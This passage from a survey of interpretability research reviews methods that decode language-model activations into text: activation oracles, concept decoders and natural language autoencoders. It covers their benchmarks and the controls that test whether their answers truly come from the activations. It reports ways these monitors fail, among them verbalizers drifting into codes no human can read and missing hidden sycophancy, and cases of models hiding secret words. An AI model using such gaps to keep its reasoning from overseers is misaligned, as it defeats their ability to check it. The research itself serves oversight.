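*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traced some of the oracles' faults to the LatentQA dataset, which Karvonen and colleagues had reused. Many of the dataset's questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and those details may be hard to recover from the activations. A decoder trained on such questions learns to guess, or to give answers too vague to be wrong. The questions are also about the prompt's content, whereas researchers usually want to know about the target model's own reasoning. The model that wrote the questions, o1-preview, was also out of date by 2026.

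The replacement questions come from the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The decoder receives activations only from the first part. For example, the first part might contain a failed attempt to factor an equation, and the question might be what the model will try next. Sonnet is told to write questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but could plausibly be answered from the activations.

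The correct answer therefore comes from what the model went on to write rather than from an instruction it might have ignored. But Sonnet can only judge whether the activations are likely to contain the answer, so some questions may still be unanswerable, and training on those would reward guessing, as it did with the old questions.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the text for context prediction. On a web page, the next words are the author's, and the target model's activations may say little about them beyond what the earlier words already reveal. The team used the target model's own reasoning instead, so that the next words depend on its activations. They also read from deeper layers, and from several at once, and doubled the strength of the injection:

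h′ = h + 2 · |h| · v / |v|

To measure the effects, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests with scores adjusted for chance. The tests include predicting whether a model is about to change its line of reasoning, and checking whether the oracle's answer changes when the same tokens follow a different earlier text. The table shows the gains for Qwen3-8B. The first four rows give the effect of each change when it was the only one:

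| Change | Gain on AObench |
|---|---|
| New questions in place of LatentQA's | 0.066 |
| Layer 22 instead of layer 18 | 0.025 |
| Layers 21 to 25 together | 0.05 |
| The model's own reasoning in place of web text | 0.03 |
| Double injection strength | Small |
| Complete recipe | 0.191 (from 0.244 to 0.435) |

The new questions made the largest difference. The gain from the model's own reasoning is harder to interpret, because the new questions also come from such reasoning and may already provide much of the same benefit. Doubling the injection strength barely changed the overall score but noticeably reduced invented details.

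Bauer and colleagues describe the improvement in what the oracle can do as marginal, despite the increase from 0.244 to 0.435. They think the main benefit is that the oracle is easier to use, because its answers are more specific and follow the question more closely. The team designed both the recipe and the benchmark, and some of the tests measure the faults that the recipe was meant to fix. Language models graded the open-ended answers, and the team warns that these grades are noisy.

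They also trained oracles on narrow tasks, such as detecting one property of a chain of thought. These oracles could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it. A probe also uses much less compute, so it is still the better choice for a fixed question with plenty of labelled examples. An oracle is more useful when nobody has collected examples for the question.

### Decoding what a model assumes about its user

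Transluce, a research organisation, had already checked its labels against a model's behaviour. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to describe what a model infers about its user. These inferences can affect how helpful the model is. For example, a model that infers that its user is paranoid may reinforce unfounded fears.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same data, gives an example. A system prompt states that the user is a woman, and the user asks what might help with brain fog. The decoder receives the activations of the user's message and has to answer which gender, if any, the assistant is assuming. To check that the target model had formed the belief, Choi and colleagues asked it several further questions and kept only dialogues in which its replies were consistent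 with the attribute. The labels are still noisy, but they no longer depend only on the attribute given in the prompt.

The resulting decoder was more accurate than asking the model directly. It also worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internals. However, it only describes the user, so it can't replace a general oracle.

### A readable step between the activation and the answer

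An oracle's answer gives no indication of which part of the activation it rests on. A Predictive Concept Decoder makes this easier to trace by forcing the information through a short list of concepts. Its encoder replaces the activation a of each token with a simplified version:

a′ = E · top16(W · a + b)

W and b give the activation a score for each of 32,768 concepts, and "top16" keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. E turns the remaining scores back into a list of 4,096 numbers. The decoder receives these simplified activations and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

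Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, without any labels. They took passages of 48 tokens and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 32. The decoder then had to predict the last 16 tokens from the simplified activations of the middle 16. In a training run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts went out of use until the team added a term to the loss that pushes unused concepts towards the activations closest to them.

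Next, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about 78 of the 80 user attributes in Choi and colleagues' data, keeping gender and age for testing. With at least 36 million tokens of web text, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the complete activations. The concepts had to be learned together with the decoder, since an encoder trained separately to reconstruct activations gave poor results. However, the limit of 16 concepts lowered performance on some harder tasks.

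The concepts are easier to inspect than a full activation, but they don't always explain the answer. An automated system wrote a description of each one from the texts where it was most active. In a dialogue where the model assumed the user was male, the relevant concepts had descriptions such as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". A reader can guess the connection to gender, but it isn't in the description.

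### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made an NLA from two modified copies of the target model.

One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes these passages as input and produces a list of numbers that should match the original activation. It receives nothing else about the original, so any information it recovers must come from the text.

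The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the original activations from their mean)

Suppose the original activations have an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.2. The variance explained is then 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

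Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, which is needed because an unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model is probably "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

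The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It has four steps, which the team repeats many times:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description.
3. Each description earns a reward, which is higher the smaller the squared error. If four descriptions give errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the one with 0.2 more likely and the one with 0.4 less likely.
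4. The reconstructor adjusts its own weights to bring its results closer to the original.

A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start. The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The method needs no correct answers about activations, but it still relies on human and model assumptions. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries by guessing from the text, without access to any activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt for these summaries "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases. This may partly explain why the verbalizer tends to describe what a model "expects" or "suspects".

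As with oracles, the activations from one layer at one token may not contain everything of interest. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer for Qwen3-8B the activations from layers 8 to 35 together, but still had the reconstructor rebuild only layer 24. The new version did about as well as the original or better on all their tests, and was more sensitive to information in early layers. Adding a summary of earlier tokens' activations made it better at telling which period a piece of prose came from, but had little effect on the other tests.

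### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the variance explained went up, because the text had become a code that the reconstructor could use but no human could read.

A verbalizer can also earn the reward by copying the input text. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its longest word-for-word copies from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the original version. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description. It explained 64% of the variance, while the complete autoencoder explained about 80%. A system that only quoted its input could therefore get most of the score. Its quotations would be accurate,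 but a researcher would learn nothing from them that isn't already in the transcript.

Descriptions can lose useful content as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs and found that results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to reveal the period of a text. The researchers suggest that details that help rebuild the activation may have displaced details that matter to someone investigating the model.

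Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor needs a text that distinguishes an activation from others in order to rebuild it, but that the text doesn't have to be true. Similarly, a shelf mark can lead a librarian to the right book without describing its contents.

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the assistant is bored" whenever Llama's activation encoded an instruction to be evasive, as in the kettle example. The reconstructor would see this pairing repeatedly in training and learn to produce the evasive activation from the word "bored". It would then reconstruct the activation very accurately from a false description.

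The warm start makes such a code less likely, because both models start out using words in roughly their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The variance explained dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But the test would miss the false description in the kettle example, because the reconstructor would produce much the same activation from "uninterested" as from "bored".

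A more direct test was to delete single claims from a description and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones, so reconstruction depends somewhat more on true claims. But the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The test also concerned claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and we don't know whether the result holds for claims about the model's beliefs or intentions.

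Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer an extra reward for accurate claims, using Claude Opus 4.8 to compare its descriptions with the text and with likely continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague claims are rarely wrong. Using it only for 50 extra rounds at the end improved accuracy with little loss in other respects. The reward doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge can't check them.

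Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that its researchers look for themes in the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

### Labels, cost and the choice of question

The designs in the table differ most in whether a researcher can choose which question to ask and in how much text one reading requires.

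| Design | Source of the training answers | Output of one reading | Chosen question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | Instructions to the target model | One answer about a set of activations | Yes |
| Activation Oracle | Instructions, labelled datasets and surrounding text | One answer about a set of activations | Yes |
| User-belief decoder | User attributes, checked against the model's replies | One answer about a set of activations | Only about the user |
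| Predictive Concept Decoder | Web text, then user attributes | One answer, with up to 16 concepts per token | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | Claude's summaries, then none | About 500 tokens for each activation | No |

An autoencoder would write about 100,000 tokens to describe every activation at one layer for a 200-token reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An oracle can take all 200 activations at once and answer a question about them in a sentence, but it has to run again for each new question.

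Shorter descriptions would help. The post *nla explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that, in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small penalty on length made the descriptions about 40% shorter, while variance explained fell by only 0.015. Another option is to average neighbouring activations in groups of 16 and describe each average, so that the reply would need 13 descriptions instead of 200. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging works well for information spread over a whole passage, such as signs that the model is making something up, but badly for information concentrated at one token.

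Autoencoders also take more compute to train. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. The oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on H200s. But an autoencoder doesn't need retraining for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders explained almost as much variance on lightly fine-tuned copies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers unchanged to models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, and the word still appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. Karvonen and colleagues likewise used their oracles on fine-tuned copies without further training.

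A question put to an oracle can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether an assistant is being unhelpful, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes that plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is therefore stronger evidence. It can also include possibilities that nobody would have thought to ask about. But if the description doesn't mention helpfulness, the researcher learns little, since the verbalizer may have omitted it in favour of details that are more useful for reconstruction.

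Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA questions. The resulting oracles beat one that had no earlier training on activations. But starting from context prediction often worked about as well and took less compute. Further reinforcement learning of the verbalizer didn't reliably improve the answers, and rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. Bauer and colleagues still expect autoencoders to become the better starting point. They think better questions would have helped this experiment, since it used the dataset they blame for vague answers and guessing.

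## Checking that an answer comes from the activations

A decoder can answer correctly without having read anything about the target model's state. In an example based on *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), the target is solving a maths problem, has just written the words "modular arithmetic", and is about to stop and check its work. An oracle receives the activations of the last few tokens and answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. This answer could come from three places:

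- the target's internal state, if the activations encode doubt about this step;
- the nearby text, if the oracle recovers the words "modular arithmetic" from the activations and guesses the rest, which is called text inversion;
- the oracle's own knowledge, if it learned in training that solvers often slip up on such problems.

Each possibility has its own control:

| Possible source | Control |
|---|---|
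| The target's internal state | Keep the tokens the same, change the target's state, and see whether the answer changes |
| The nearby text | Give the text and the question to a model that receives no activations |
| The decoder's own knowledge | Ask the decoder without activations, or ask about facts that only the target has learned |

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines information as privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. This is a strict standard. In the hidden-persona test described earlier, the decoder read the persona from activations, but the persona came from the system prompt, so anyone with the complete input could have found it there.

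### Answering from the text alone

Pan and colleagues tested their decoder on facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in a phrase. Li and colleagues repeated this test with a baseline, an ordinary copy of the model that received the phrase and the question as text, without any activations.

They trained new LIT decoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for Ministral-8B-Instruct, a model from the French company Mistral. They used Pan and colleagues' code with few changes and report that their results agree with the original ones. This makes it less likely that the failed attempt by Mansuri and colleagues points to a problem with the method itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

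| Question | LIT, Llama | Text only, Llama | LIT, Ministral | Text only, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 82 | 77 | 85 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 48 | 45 |
| Position an athlete plays | 66 | 59 | 59 | 57 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84 | 76 | 78 | 83 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 43 | 39 | 67 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 61 | 68 |

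For Llama, the decoder did significantly better on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. Overall, the activations gave it no advantage. Patchscopes averaged only 38% for Llama and 27% for Ministral.

A tie doesn't show whether the decoder used the activations. An ordinary copy of Llama given the same phrase computes much the same activations on the way to its answer, so we would expect the two to do about equally well even if the decoder read the activations perfectly.

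### Recovering the text from the activations

Li and colleagues also tested whether text inversion is possible. They trained inverters, models whose only task was to reproduce a text from its layer 15 activations, on 8.8 million web passages.

A Llama inverter given the activations of every token reproduced unfamiliar phrases almost word for word. It scored 95 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 100. The best inverter scored 13 when given only the last token's activation. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the year and the kind of event but names the wrong stadium.

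The researchers then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. It answered 64% of the questions correctly with text recovered from all the activations, the same as LIT, and averaged about 31% with text recovered from one activation. Patchscopes, which also reads one activation, scored 38% under a generous rule that counts a question as correct if any of 32 attempts contains the answer. With a single attempt, Patchscopes averaged about 10%.

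So the activations contain enough of the text to explain LIT's scores on these questions. LIT decoders could be answering by recovering the text, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses two models to read activations. The first reconstructs the text from an activation without seeing the question, so the question can't influence the reconstruction. The second answers from the reconstruction alone, so people can inspect the text behind an answer. The drawback is that the second model can only use what the reconstruction conveys.

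### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues separated the target's knowledge from the decoder's by using facts that only the target had learned. They invented 72 people, gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and fine-tuned target models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. In the test, the target reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder must complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for" from the target's activations.

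This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the researchers reassigned the attributes at random, so that Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. PersonaQA-Fantasy uses made-up names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama:

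| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 36 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 17 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| Original | LIT | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
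| Fantasy | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT did well only when the attributes could be guessed from the name. The target model could complete sentences about the people in the fantasy version correctly 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute, so missing information in the target model doesn't explain LIT's low scores on that version.

Guessing may explain Patchscopes' apparent improvement on sports and games in the shuffled version, because it gets 32 attempts and there are few common sports and board games. When the researchers also gave a text-only model 32 attempts, it scored 19% on both.

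The clearest evidence comes from scoring the same answers against different labels. For a target trained on the shuffled facts, LIT's answers about countries matched what the target had learned 3% of the time and the original, unshuffled countries 94% of the time. The decoder had evidently recovered the name Mohammad Aziz from the activations and supplied Pakistan from its own knowledge. Because the answers depended on both text inversion and the decoder's knowledge, a control for only one of them could miss the problem.

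The Ministral results show that beating a text-only baseline doesn't prove the decoder read the target's knowledge. On the original version, LIT named the right country 100% of the time and the text-only model 3%, but on the shuffled version LIT scored 1%. The text-only model had done badly mainly because it refused to answer or didn't reach the answer within the 20-token limit.

### Facts the target never learned

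The zero scores on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. To answer correctly, the decoder has to write "Veloria", a word that did not appear in its training data. It might fail even if it can detect that the activation encodes a particular country.

Li and colleagues therefore made a larger version of the fantasy world, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained the decoder on some of the people's biographies before training it to read activations. On people whose biographies only the target model had been trained on, LIT averaged 24% accuracy, about the same as a linear probe (25%). This suggests that vocabulary was part of the problem, although guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time.

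They then reversed the setup, so that the decoder had learned about the fantasy world and the target, an ordinary Llama, had not. A decoder that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45% depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. When the target's input contained a name the decoder had learned about, the decoder gave its own facts about that person as if they came from the target. An investigator could conclude from such an answer that a model has learned something it has never encountered.

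One possible remedy is to use a decoder from another model family, which would share less of the target's knowledge. But a Ministral decoder trained on Llama's activations correctly answered at most 20% of each kind of factual question, compared with 41% to 84% for the Llama decoder. The team cautions that better training might improve its accuracy.

Natural language autoencoders may have a similar problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports explanations that drew on the verbalizer's own processing instead of the monitored model's.

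The wording of the question can also supply the answer. Li and colleagues gave a LIT decoder activations from a phrase about a New Zealand coin. The decoder corrected the question's tentative guess that the currency was the forint to the New Zealand dollar, but when the question firmly stated that it was the shekel, its answer matched that claim. Even neutral rewording lowered LIT's accuracy by 4 points on average, and by far more for some questions about food.

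### Same tokens, different internal state

Facts are a convenient test because they have definite answers, but people more often use oracles to learn about a model's reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues tested the released Activation Oracles for Qwen3 on tasks about reasoning, and designed several of them so that the nearby text would not help.

In one test, the target model received a problem either complete or with some information missing. For example, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete one gives only its floor area. The team found 54 neutral fragments in the solutions, such as "That means we only need to", which don't reveal which version the model is working on. They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information, in three situations:

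| Problem | Text at the point of reading | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own solution | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own solution | 78% |
| Incomplete | Exact tokens from the complete problem's solution | 57% |

The first and third situations have identical tokens, but the target's problem is incomplete in the third. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information in more than half of the cases where nothing was missing, and it almost never identified the missing information.

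The result suggests that the oracle relied on the tokens. But the comparison is informative only if the target's activations at those tokens encode that the problem is missing a measurement. The target may not represent this until it needs the measurement, in which case no method could read it from an earlier fragment. If a probe could distinguish the complete and incomplete problems from the same activations, that would show that the activations contained information the oracle failed to report.

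In a related test, the target had to answer arithmetic problems without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number from activations just before the reply. In four examples with true answers ranging from −8369 to 2408, the oracle predicted 10 every time. It made up numbers even for 1 + 1, so difficulty doesn't explain the failure. The team notes that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's likely answers without coming first, but they didn't check this. The oracle was also close to chance on a test of sycophancy.

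### Editing the reasoning

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and go back to check something. Jakkli and colleagues took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model backtracked, and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason. They did not change the tokens that the oracle read.

In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. It originally used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the oracle answered that the model was exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model checked only the last digit. The oracle then correctly answered that the model was uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit".

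Across 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8, gave the old answer in 5, and changed to a wrong answer in 2. All 8 correct answers repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it read, such as "units digit" in the multiplication example. The oracle received no activations from those words, so attention must have carried the information forward. The correct answers aren't encouraging, though, because someone could have found the same keywords by reading the transcript.

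### Censored topics

Earlier work by the same team found that Qwen3-32B has learned facts about topics censored in China but gives false answers about them or refuses to discuss them. An oracle that could read these facts from Qwen's activations during a refusal would be very useful. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen that has learned the same facts, so it could state them without reading the activations.

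Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle about censorship in conversations on Falun Gong, Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The oracle detected it in 5 of 9 answers when given the activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript also detected it in 5 of 9, and gave more detail about what was being censored on two of the topics.

Nine answers are too few to show that activations make the oracle worse, but they do show why a correct answer on these topics isn't evidence that it read the activations. The team suspects that training the oracle on varied questions loosened Qwen's censorship, which would make the oracle more likely to state facts it had already learned.

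### Evidence that decoders read more than the text

Some results are hard to explain by text inversion or the decoder's own knowledge. In one example from the same study, Jakkli and colleagues steered the target with a vector for "pirate" at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, the target answered a question about its day almost as it did without steering, and a language model given the reply detected no change. But the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The target started writing like a pirate only at higher strengths.

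The oracle must have read this from the activations, since the text contained nothing about the sea. However, the researchers had added the pirate direction to the activations themselves. A model's own doubts or intentions may be represented more weakly, or spread over many tokens, so an oracle might not be able to read them.

The evidence from backtracking is weaker. The team examined 2,300 points where the model changed course and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 230 times. After the team removed cases a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 100 remained, or roughly 5% of the total.

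Such filtering will always leave some correct answers, even if the oracle is only guessing. If an oracle and a text-only model each guessed correctly a tenth of the time, independently of each other, removing the text-only model's successes would still leave nine tenths of the oracle's correct guesses. To show that the remaining answers came from the activations, the team would also have to run the oracle on activations from unrelated problems and see how often it was right.

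Bauer and colleagues found that the number of activations matters on this task. Given only the last token's activation, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3-8B scored 1.26 out of 5 for explaining why the model would backtrack. With activations from about 20 tokens, the oracle matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text. With 50 tokens, it scored 2.10 and exceeded the ordinary model.

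But only the oracle had special training. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues gave a text-only model the same training, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would offer no advantage for monitoring a model whose full text is available, though they could still show whether a particular activation contains certain information or help audit a different version of the model.

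Fine-tuned targets provide better evidence because their weights can hold information that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* ran the same prompt through three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word. The same verbalizer named a different word for each copy, which neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain.

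Even correct guesses need to be compared with the rate of false positives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* counted how often descriptions named a secret word when the model was hiding a different one. This was rare for most words, but for one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for copies hiding another word. Correctly naming "book" is therefore weak evidence that the verbalizer found the secret.

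### Why the two groups' PersonaQA results differ

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on invented biographies from a version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, which they rebuilt because the original wasn't public. The oracles named about 14% of the attributes in the open models and 35% in Claude. Li and colleagues' LIT decoder averaged under 4% on their own shuffled version, not significantly better than using the text alone.

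The training data probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues trained their decoder only on Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and Karvonen and colleagues also got poor results in Qwen3-8B from an oracle trained only on these questions. The training data don't explain the result for Claude, where the broader data made little difference.

The two groups also used different layers and scored answers differently. Li and colleagues averaged over layers 1 to 15, although their decoder had trained on layer 15, and looked for the exact answer in the first 20 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues used only the middle layer, asked complete questions, and accepted common alternatives such as "hockey" for "ice hockey". Their oracles did much worse on classification tasks when given activations from the earliest layers, so averaging over early layers may have lowered Li and colleagues'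 scores.

The target models also differed. Li and colleagues continued training a base Llama model on the biographies as plain text, while Karvonen and colleagues used chat models and put each biography in a reply to a message giving the person's name. That format is closer to the test prompt, "My name is", and may have led the model to recall more of the biography at that prompt. Using a chat model isn't enough by itself to raise the results, because Li and colleagues' results were just as low with Ministral, a chat model.

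The two sets of results are compatible. A decoder trained only on instructions mostly answered from its own associations with the name. An oracle with broader training recovered some facts it could not have learned in training, because it was trained only on the original model, before the biographies were added. But in the open models, about six out of seven of its answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the fantasy version, so their results don't show whether an oracle can report an attribute it has no word for.

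These facts were not strictly privileged either, since the fine-tuned models could usually state them when asked open questions. But on the yes-or-no questions that the models handled badly, the oracles reading the Llama and Qwen models' activations did better than the models themselves. This is closer to privileged information, because the oracles could use knowledge that the models failed to use when asked the same way.

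### The controls in order

The controls that take the least effort come first. Suppose again that a system prompt tells Llama to be vague, a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the decoder answers that the assistant will be evasive.

1. Ask the same question without activations, leaving the placeholders unchanged. If the decoder still predicts an evasive assistant, the answer may come from the question or from the decoder's training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' study, recommends this check for every evaluation.
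2. Reword the question, and try a version that suggests the opposite answer. If the decoder now agrees that the assistant will be very helpful, its answers depend too much on the wording.
3. Give a text-only model the tokens whose activations the decoder received, here just the user's message. If it also predicts an evasive assistant, text inversion could explain the decoder's answer. Then give it everything up to that point, including the system prompt. If it succeeds only with the full text, the decoder may have read something that attention carried forward, but the activations weren't needed to find it out. The text-only model should have similar training and enough room to answer.
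4. Replace the activations with ones from an unrelated conversation. Bauer and colleagues call this the swap test. The answer should change, but a change doesn't rule out text inversion, because the text is different too.
5. Change only the system prompt, as in the earlier kettle example, so that the decoder reads identical tokens. If the answer stays the same, use a probe to check whether the two sets of activations differ in the relevant way. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words, so a failure could have either cause.
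6. If the evasiveness might come from training instead of a prompt, run the same text through versions of the model with and without that training. The decoder should report evasiveness only for the version that has it. This control comes last because it requires a second model, and an investigator who has only the suspect model may have no clean version to compare it with.

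## Measuring errors and setting a threshold

A reading can come from the activations and still be wrong. Researchers measure how often this happens by running a reader on examples with known labels and counting its mistakes. The right way to count them depends on whether the reader produces a number, a yes or no, or a sentence, and each of the usual measures misses some kind of error.

### From a score to a yes or no

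Suppose a researcher shows an oracle the activations of six replies, three of them sycophantic, and asks "Is this reply sycophantic?" each time. These are the probabilities the oracle gives to "Yes":

| Replies | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Not sycophantic | 0.15, 0.05, 0.02 |

To get the AUC, the researcher compares each sycophantic reply with each non-sycophantic reply. The sycophantic reply has the higher probability in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But the oracle writes whichever answer is more probable, which is "No" all six times, so its accuracy (the share of answers that are right) is 50%, no better than guessing.

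The researcher can do better by choosing a lower threshold, or cut-off. A threshold of 0.08 catches all three sycophantic replies but raises a false alarm on one of the others. A threshold of 0.17 raises no false alarms but catches only two of the sycophantic replies.

AUC measures how well a reader ranks examples, regardless of the threshold, so it can't be used to choose a threshold or estimate how many errors to expect at it. Accuracy does depend on the threshold, but it combines missed cases and false alarms into one number. A reader that ranks examples well can also have poor accuracy because it outputs "No" too often.

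### The dispute over sycophancy

Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle on moral dilemmas from Scruples, a public dataset. They chose dilemmas where Qwen3-32B reliably picked answer A but switched to B when the prompt hinted that the user preferred B. The model's written reasoning defended B without mentioning the user. The oracle received activations from ten cases with the hint and ten without, along with questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

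With activations from the whole reply, the oracle's AUC was 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, which suggests that they contained information the oracle's answers did not reflect. But the team scored the probe on the examples it was trained on, which it may have partly memorised. The replies with the hint also gave B as the answer while the others gave A, so the probe may have detected which answer was given rather than why.

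Bauer and colleagues replied that the poor results arose largely because oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, as in the six-reply example. On their own sycophancy task, also based on Scruples, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83 when they ranked the cases by the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". Rewording the question also affected the AUC much less than the accuracy.

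The reader's tendency to answer "No" nearly every time is a good reason to distrust an accuracy near 50%, but it doesn't directly explain an AUC of 0.60. It would lower the AUC only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated it from the written answers rather than the underlying probabilities. Written answers allow only two scores, so nearly all the examples would tie and couldn't be ranked.

The two AUCs are not directly comparable because Jakkli and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and activations from the whole reply, while Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and used activations from the chain of thought. The earlier test also had only ten cases of each kind, for which a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85 around an AUC of 0.60. That range includes both guessing and the later result.

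Both results may fail to carry over to other kinds of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in to a user on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on factual cases had an AUC of 0.91 on new factual cases but only 0.61 on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. The Scruples dilemmas are closer to opinions, so they may be weak evidence of whether an oracle would detect a model endorsing a false statement.

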